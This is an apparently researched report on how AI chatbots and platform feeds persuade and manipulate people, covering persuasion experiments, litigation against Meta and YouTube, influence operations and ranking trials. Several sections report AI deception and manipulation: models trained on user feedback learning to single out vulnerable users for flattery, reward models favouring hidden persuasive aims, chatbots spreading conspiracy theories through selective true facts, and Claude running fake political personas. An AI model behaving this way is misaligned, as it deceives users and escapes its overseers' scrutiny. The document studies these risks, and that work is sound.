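
The counts are rough. A language model did the counting, and only for the policy conversations. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with ordinary people's labels on only 57% of a set of harder examples.

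A larger gap is that both chatbots hid their goals. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires an open goal, so neither chatbot was engaged in it. The experiments therefore compare heavy-handed covert influence with a subtler kind. A fourth group, talking to a chatbot that openly argued for one side, would have shown how much the concealment mattered. The results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

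### Facts, personalisation and political views

If manipulative tactics add little, the best-supported explanation for why chatbots persuade people is the information they provide. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's views about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

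The researchers randomly varied the strategy the model followed. Telling it to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Two strategies did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, a technique that political campaigners use to draw out people's own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

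Personalisation mattered much less. Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. These results are evidence against the fear that chatbots will find each person's psychological weaknesses, though a company with years of someone's private conversations would know far more about them than the researchers did.

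Persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share was only 62%, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness better than an account of it as deliberate trickery.

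Results from real election campaigns are similar. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the paper, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

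Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get sympathisers to act. That ability may depend on techniques such as asking for small commitments first.

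### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, for some participants, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

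Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), about as much as a campaign advertisement. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a separate group by 0.36 SD, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The secret instruction had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even among people who did receive the argument, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

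The users were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this could lose customers, although these participants knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive messages. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and covered one issue, so a company that slanted its chatbot's answers on many issues, or trained its model to persuade, might have a larger effect.

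### Changing minds about conspiracy theories

The best candidate for benign persuasion by chatbots is a series of experiments on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

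The chatbot gave people accurate reasons, but the researchers had described it to participants as neutral, so its goal was not open. Their follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether the concealment mattered. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
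| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Responses about half as long | 13.8 |
| Chatbot told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Knowing the chatbot's aim made no detectable difference, though the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. A long exchange does not seem to have been necessary either. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else.

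This is about as close as the experiments come to rational persuasion, because the chatbot responded to the reasons people gave, and most of its effect depended on doing so.

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version gave similar results. Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest one's, and did not think it was more biased.

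When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories effectively, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions. Correcting the false claims immediately afterwards left people more sceptical than they had been at the start, but nobody is there to provide such corrections in everyday life.

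### What training on approval can teach

Training chatbots on users' ratings is risky because people may rate a misleading chatbot highly. The simplest result is flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. But some users are easier to please with bad answers than others, so a model can get higher ratings by treating those users differently.

Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's users give honest advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and flattery 60% of the time. The other 2% give honest advice a thumbs-up 30% of the time and flattery 90%. The chatbot gets a thumbs-up 79% of the time if it is honest with everyone, 61% if it flatters everyone, and 80.2% if it is honest with the first group and flatters the second. Training that rewards thumbs-ups therefore favours a chatbot that can pick out the vulnerable group. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a chatbot would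 have a 36% chance of seeing no flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it does not show that any company's chatbot has learned it.

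Later work with real conversations suggests that approval is a poor safeguard. Velez and colleagues found high ratings for misleading chatbots and also a preference for subtle influence. They took opening messages from 437 of their conversations and generated two replies to each, one under the secret instruction and one under the instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the subtle replies 0.41 SD higher. The researchers did not train a chatbot on those scores, but a developer who did would reward it for hiding its aim.

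Telling users about the influence as it happens may protect them better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw on-screen labels for the chatbot's manipulative tactics and an explanation of what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than other participants' did.

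Checking whether influence survives disclosure is not a reliable way to tell persuasion from manipulation. The conspiracy dialogues would pass this test and Smith and colleagues' chatbot would fail it, but the two disclosures were very different, since one announced an aim and the other labelled particular sentences as manipulative. Suspicion can also weaken good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that argued for the consensus view among economists, with instructions not to deceive, was less convincing when people thought it was politically biased.

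### Whether true but one-sided argument is benign

A chatbot could avoid every tactic on DeepMind's list, state only facts and still present just one side. The case for calling this benign is that it treats people as able to weigh evidence. Lawyers, campaigners and charities all argue one side, and few people call them manipulative for leaving out their opponents' best points. On this view, a chatbot that argues well is no worse than a good debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found chatbots more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, but being better at giving reasons is not wrong in itself.

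True statements can still mislead. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. People can't easily spot what is missing, particularly when a chatbot makes more than twenty claims in a few minutes. Checking each claim would not help, because each one may be true.

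Scale makes a chatbot's omissions worse. A court hears a lawyer for each side, and rival campaigns answer each other, but someone asking a chatbot for advice may hear only from the chatbot. If the developer slanted the chatbot, millions of people would get the same omissions in private. Argyle writes in a *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, that the democratic ideal of persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

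Whether a chatbot's persuasion is manipulative depends largely on what the listener believes the chatbot to be. People expect a campaign's chatbot to leave out the other side's case and can look for it elsewhere. They have no reason to look if they believe an assistant is impartial, so the same true statements are closer to manipulation when they come from the assistant. Telling people that a chatbot is partisan does not fully solve this, since they may still be unable to find what it left out.

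The eight-week experiment suggests that secretly slanting a general assistant through its instructions alone has been less effective than many people feared, at least on one issue. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors may be able to detect it by repeatedly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. Besides checking facts, the auditors would have to ask about both sides of an issue and compare what the chatbot left out.

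## Who steers users and with what intent, from court records and investigations

Velez and colleagues wrote their chatbot's secret instruction, so they knew whose aim it served. People outside a company rarely know whose aim its feed serves. A post about immigration might reach a user because it is likely to earn advertising revenue, because the platform's owner wants people to see it, because a foreign government paid for fake likes, or because the software misjudged what the user wanted. To find out why, investigators rely on internal documents, sworn testimony, leaked plans and unexplained changes in what a platform shows.

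| Actor | Usual aim | What it controls | Main case | Proof of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Revenue | Ranking, design and notifications | Meta and YouTube | Strong that they sought more use and knew of risks to children, weaker that they wanted children to lose control |
| Owners with political aims | Political influence | Ranking, staff and their own accounts | X | Fair that Elon Musk had his own posts boosted, weak that he had the ranking favour a party |
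| States and their contractors | Influence over voters | Fake accounts, fake websites and paid promoters | Russia's Social Design Agency | Strong, from its own plans |
| Advertisers and fraudsters | Money from users | Their own advertisements and posts | Scams on Facebook and Instagram | Strong for the fraudsters |
| Nobody | None | Nothing directly | Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Little sign that anyone wanted the harm |

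Betting operators belong in the first row. A firm intends harm in a strong sense if it wants people to lose control of their use, and in a weaker sense if it wants more use and accepts that some people will lose control. Most of the court evidence concerns the weaker sense.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury was a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that they had addicted her and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap, which she also sued, settled before the trial.

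In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms. It decided that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn users adequately (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation. Later the same day it awarded another $3 million in punitive damages (Janjevic, 2026, *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case*).

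Kaley had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, but not that social media was the only cause or the main one. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the other ten about liability.

One of Kaley's lawyers later gave a US Senate subcommittee a written account of the evidence. Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, is partisan, but she reproduces many of the documents. They show clearly that both companies set out to increase use. A YouTube presentation from 2013 set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, up from 175 million, and named autoplay as one way to get there. Another, from 2016, said that the team behind the main app aspired to make it "addictive". In October 2023, after a group of states sued Meta, an employee wrote in a group chat that the core algorithm was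 "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" for teenagers, as for everyone else. (Vpvs are viewport views, a count of posts that appear on the screen.)

Other documents concern children too young to have accounts. Instagram's minimum age is 13, but Meta estimated that more than four million younger children were using it in 2015. An internal document from 2018 said that to win over teenagers the company "must bring them in as tweens". According to another, people who joined Facebook at 11 were almost four times as likely to stay as those who joined at 20. In a 2020 email about age limits, an employee called Meta's position "just indefensible" because the company banned under-13s but could not enforce the ban. The same email discussed a sign-up screen that would use colour to steer people towards saying they were 13. That would have been a dark pattern, though the email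 recommended rejecting it.

There is also evidence that staff warned of harm. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes a chat in which a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug". In 2020 a vice president of product design objected when Meta decided to bring back filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. One of the vice president's daughters had been in hospital partly for body dysmorphia. Mark Zuckerberg supported lifting the ban on the filters but not promoting them. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Instagram, testified that he took data on harm to Zuckerberg and got no reply.

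Company targets are better evidence of intent than employees' chats, because a target of a billion hours determines what hundreds of engineers work on. A researcher who compares her employer to a drug dealer is giving an opinion, and people in the industry may call an app "addictive" as a compliment, as reviewers do with novels.

The most quoted line, from a 2012 YouTube email, gave the goal as "viewer addiction", but it came from a review of an app for making videos. Lanier includes it in her account of the trial evidence. In a report carried by Newswav, Google called such excerpts "cherry-picked" and said they mischaracterised its work.

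### The companies' defence

Meta argued that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Its lawyer also told jurors that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists (Fortune, 2026).

YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026) reports YouTube's claim that Kaley averaged 29 minutes a day on the site over the previous five years, and that she said before the trial that she did not consider herself an addict. She averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, the part of YouTube with endless scrolling. These figures are a good reason to doubt that endless scrolling on YouTube did her much harm. But the five-year average begins when she was about 15, nine years after she started using YouTube,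 and her use had fallen as she got older.

Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams goals for time spent. Most of the internal documents about such goals do date from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But in a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said his main aim was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Zuckerberg also estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, according to KQ2. Critics respond that Meta wants teenagers because they will become adult users, and the company's own study of people who joined at 11 supports that argument.

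Zuckerberg's main argument was about incentives. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes him asking why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, they might keep using it because each item captures their attention before they think about stopping.

Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. If so, the company would be protected by Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused in June, finding "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of the content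 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

Kuhl also found substantial evidence that Meta had acted with "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors, according to a passage of her ruling quoted by Kaley's lawyers in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). A company can meet that standard by knowing about a danger and going ahead anyway, even if it has no wish to addict anyone. This resembles the carelessness that Klenk considers the mark of manipulation, although a court also requires knowledge of the risk. The verdict concerns one young woman, so it cannot show how often Instagram harms its users.

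### New Mexico, the appeals court and the states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. State investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The case was more about protecting children from adults than about compulsive use, but it also involved recommendations. When asked why Instagram had kept suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults, Mosseri said the company had tried to identify risky adults and exclude them.

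In August a New Mexico judge also found that Meta had created a public nuisance. The judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers and to adopt safety measures, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). The two awards total $942 million.

Days later a federal appeals court dismissed Meta and TikTok's attempt to stop some of the federal lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid being sued, so they cannot appeal until there is a final judgment. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design. More than 3,000 federal lawsuits could continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

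The states' own case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. They accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding the risks. Jurors heard only about a week of evidence, including questions to Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that suggested teenagers close the app. The states said he had publicly praised it although few teenagers used it.

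The two sides settled on August 26. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Meta denied the allegations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18:

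- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
- no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour.

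Companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so a school board member in Los Angeles, quoted by Stocktonia, went too far in calling these changes an "implicit admission of addiction". The settlement leaves most of the ranking system unchanged. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the states in the appeal, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta can still use behavioural data to hold teenagers' attention unless they or their parents choose the other feed. It adds that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube joining in.

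### Whether a feed is a product or an editorial choice

Critics of these lawsuits say that they punish companies for editorial decisions by calling those decisions product defects. They compare platforms to a newspaper editor, who also puts gripping stories on the front page to keep people reading but can't be sued for designing an addictive newspaper. The US Supreme Court has treated the way platforms curate posts as a form of protected speech. Critics also argue that design cannot hook anyone without content, since nobody would scroll for long through an endless feed of blank posts. On this view, jurors cannot follow an instruction to ignore the content, and large damages will push companies to hide lawful posts that someone might find upsetting.

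The objection is strongest against claims about ranking, because choosing which posts to show is what an editor does. However, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. An editor who prints a story because she thinks it matters expresses a judgment, but it is less clear what a company expresses when its software shows a 14-year-old another video because it predicts the child will watch it.

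The objection is much weaker against autoplay, notifications at night or poor age checks. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less with autoplay off, although the catalogue was the same, so a feature can have its own effect even if it needs content to work. The federal trial judge has made a similar distinction, ruling that Section 230 bars some claims about features that involve publishing other people's posts but letting other claims proceed.

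### Whether X's owner tuned it for political ends

An owner may steer users for reasons other than money. Elon Musk, who bought X in 2022, spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, so many people suspect that he has biased how X ranks posts.

The best evidence concerns Elon Musk's own account. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. According to its sources inside Twitter, engineers then multiplied the ranking scores of his posts by 1,000. Musk disputed that his posts had been boosted above normal levels. If the report is right, he used the ranking for his own ends, but his motive looks more like vanity than politics.

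The code the company released the next month had labels recording whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and the company removed the labels. Such labels would make it possible to favour one party, but they do not show that anyone did.

Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for a sudden change in engagement around July 13, 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump. Views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for the other political accounts they tracked. They suggested that X might have adjusted its algorithm. But a gunman had shot Trump that day, and Musk had just become one of the best-known figures in the campaign, so his posts would have drawn more attention even if the algorithm hadn't changed.

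Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara used 120 test accounts to study X's feed before the same election and found that new accounts saw mostly right-leaning posts by default. A neutral formula could produce both this result and the shift to the right that Gauthier and colleagues measured in users' views, if conservative posts were attracting more engagement at the time. The main weights that X published in August 2026 contain no reward for either party, though outsiders cannot confirm that X uses them.

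In July 2025, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether X had manipulated its algorithm. In February 2026 they had X's Paris offices searched, which researchers have no power to do. X denied wrongdoing and called the investigation politically motivated. To prove that X tuned its algorithm for political ends, prosecutors would need an instruction from Musk, a record of a change to the code, or testimony from an engineer who made such a change.

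### Russian contractors and Romania's annulled election

Governments that want to influence foreign voters usually do not control platforms' ranking algorithms, so they try to manipulate them. Leaked plans can be excellent evidence of their intent. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used in a Russian campaign called Doppelganger, which imitated the sites of real news organisations. The department's court filing included planning documents from a Moscow contractor, the Social Design Agency, that described which American voters to target before the presidential election.

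The effect is much less certain. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied a large leak of the agency's files, concluded that the agency exaggerated its success to please its funders. A contractor's claims about its own reach are therefore poor evidence, even when they come from genuine documents.

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on December 6, 2024, two days before the run-off, citing undeclared campaign finance and the manipulation of voters through digital technology. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had won the first round on November 24 with 23% of the vote. Polls had put him in single digits a few weeks earlier, and he had declared no campaign spending.

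Romania's president had declassified intelligence reports two days earlier. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks. The reports said that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. If so, the payments are good evidence that someone organised part of his rise. The reports compared the methods with Russia's but included no proof that Russia was in charge.

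Two later disclosures complicated this account. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts, according to documents that a US House committee published in February 2026. The company had removed some smaller networks of fake accounts that supported Georgescu. Although TikTok has an interest in playing down the problem, it also holds the account data.

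This evidence does not show how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate. The campaign would have had to supply about a sixth of his votes to get him into the run-off, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. That is possible, but nobody has measured how many votes it supplied. Georgescu also had real supporters. After the authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, his ally George Simion won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off, though anger over the annulment may have added to Simion's vote.

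The best study of whether reach affects votes examined an earlier Russian campaign. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with records of what they could have seen on Twitter during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that most of the heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An operation can therefore report millions of views while reaching very few people whose vote was in doubt.

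### Influence campaigns run by AI

The Russian campaign of 2016 needed offices full of people to write its posts. In January 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* that AI could replace them. Their article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that each have a lasting identity and a memory. Older bots were often detectable because they posted the same text, but accounts in a swarm could vary their wording, join a community, test which messages work and share the results.

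Schroeder and colleagues are most worried about false consensus. Someone who would ignore one stranger's opinion may change their mind if forty apparently unconnected neighbours seem to share it. Fake activity could also mislead a recommender system that learns from other people's behaviour into spreading the message to users who never encounter the swarm. If the swarm fills the web with its claims, future chatbots may learn them in training.

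Their article is a warning about what such systems could do and does not measure the effect of a real swarm. There is good evidence that people are building simpler versions. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote posts and decided when each persona should like, share or comment. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

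A few months later, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents outlined a system for profiling people and writing messages to suit them, and included files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts. The documents are evidence of planning and preparation, but not that the company used the system against Americans.

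In the chatbot experiments, a sustained conversation could move opinions several points, while passing remarks barely moved them. A swarm that only posts comments in threads may therefore achieve little unless false consensus also changes opinions. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for unlikely patterns of coordination, an independent network of observers, and ways for people to prove they are human without giving their names. Such proof would make a swarm more expensive, but it could also shut out dissidents who do not trust whoever checks it.

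### Fraudsters and the advertising system

Ad ranking can help fraudsters find victims. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's advertising software shows people more ads like those they click on, so someone who clicked on one scam ad was likely to see others.

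The fraudsters' intent is clear, but Meta's role is harder to judge. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% likelihood of fraud, and charged other suspected advertisers higher prices. Meta said the higher prices were meant to discourage them, and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. Both claims may be true, but the policy also let Meta earn money from advertisers it suspected. As in Los Angeles, the documents are better evidence of what the company knew than of what it intended.

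### Harm that nobody intended

Some harm has no such actor behind it. Mosseri acknowledged in testimony shown to the New Mexico jury that Meta's platforms may make unwanted recommendations. Fortune (2026) reports that one woman saw content about babies after a miscarriage, a recommendation that benefits nobody. The software had presumably recorded her interest in pregnancy and could not detect that the subject had become painful.

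Facebook's 2018 ranking change had much wider effects. The company gave more weight to comments and reshares, and said it wanted people to interact more with friends and family. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal memos in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Political parties in Europe had told the company they were posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%.

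Nothing in those memos suggests that Facebook set out to make Polish politics nastier. But according to the Journal, Zuckerberg resisted some of the staff's proposed fixes because they might reduce how much people interacted. By then the company knew about the harm and chose to keep the formula.

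## Field trials of designs meant to serve users

Outsiders can test whether a platform would lose its users' attention if it changed its ranking to serve them better. They can build such a ranking, run it on real feeds for months, and measure both how it affects people and how long they stay.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested new ranking designs on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Stray and colleagues held a competition for designs, picked three winners with a panel of judges, and added two designs that used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those two. A browser extension sent the top posts from each user's feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election.

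The table gives the effect of each ranking compared with ordinary feeds. Negative numbers in the last column mean worse experiences.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation (SD) | Minutes a day on X | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show reasoning, compassion, curiosity or respect | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042 | +0.48 | −0.016 |
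| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that break political stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 | −0.51 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | +0.19 | −0.068 |

The first two rankings only reordered existing posts, but they moved a typical post about 15 places in a batch of 50. For Challenging Stereotypes, a language model searched hundreds of accounts and pages for surprising posts, such as a report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Add News drew half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter from each political side, and matched them to topics the user already saw.

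Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. People became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own.

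Of the five rankings, only Add News and the one that demoted toxic posts had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually. The other three's estimated effects were in the same direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to say which of the five is best. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not detectably change, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

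The overall result is also fragile. The 1.5-degree figure falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The combined measure meets it, but that measure was one of ten main outcomes and would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. The best reason to believe the overall result is an earlier study by Piccardi and colleagues, which found a shift of about two degrees with a similar method.

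Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These small differences are changes of roughly 7% to 11% because people spent so little time on the sites on their computers. The published figures for all five rankings together are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, so the combined figures may not describe the other three. In the separate results, which are a safer guide, four of the five rankings reduced time on Facebook and four increased it on X, with Diverse Approval the exception both times. A less hostile feed therefore does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform, and X's ordinary ranking may not be the one that keeps users there longest.

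The researchers asked users whether they had recently learned something useful on each site, felt a meaningful connection, been affected badly by something or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Answers worsened slightly overall, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts to the feed from accounts the user had not chosen, and news during an election is often unpleasant. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation by nearly as much as Add News without significantly worsening the answers.

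Several limits affect how far the results apply:

- The extension worked only in a desktop browser. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites there, while more than half said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day. Most of what they saw was probably unaltered.
- About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, although the estimated effects on Democrats and Republicans were similar.
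- Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People left the altered and ordinary feeds at similar rates, so dropouts are unlikely to have created the effect, but those who stayed may be unusually patient.
- Among people who had not used X before the trial, the fall in polarisation was about half as large and not significant.

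Stray and colleagues expect the benefit to grow if politicians and journalists start writing to suit the new ranking. But people could also respond to such a ranking by phrasing hostile posts so that they pass as compassionate.

### Approval from both sides

Two of the rankings have "bridging" in their names, but they score a post's wording. Bridging-based ranking in the usual sense looks at who approves of a post, and favours content approved of by people who usually disagree. Suppose 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning people read two posts:

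| | Left-leaning readers who like it | Right-leaning readers who like it | Total likes | Lower of the two approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a joke about a right-wing candidate | 135 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 140 | 10% |
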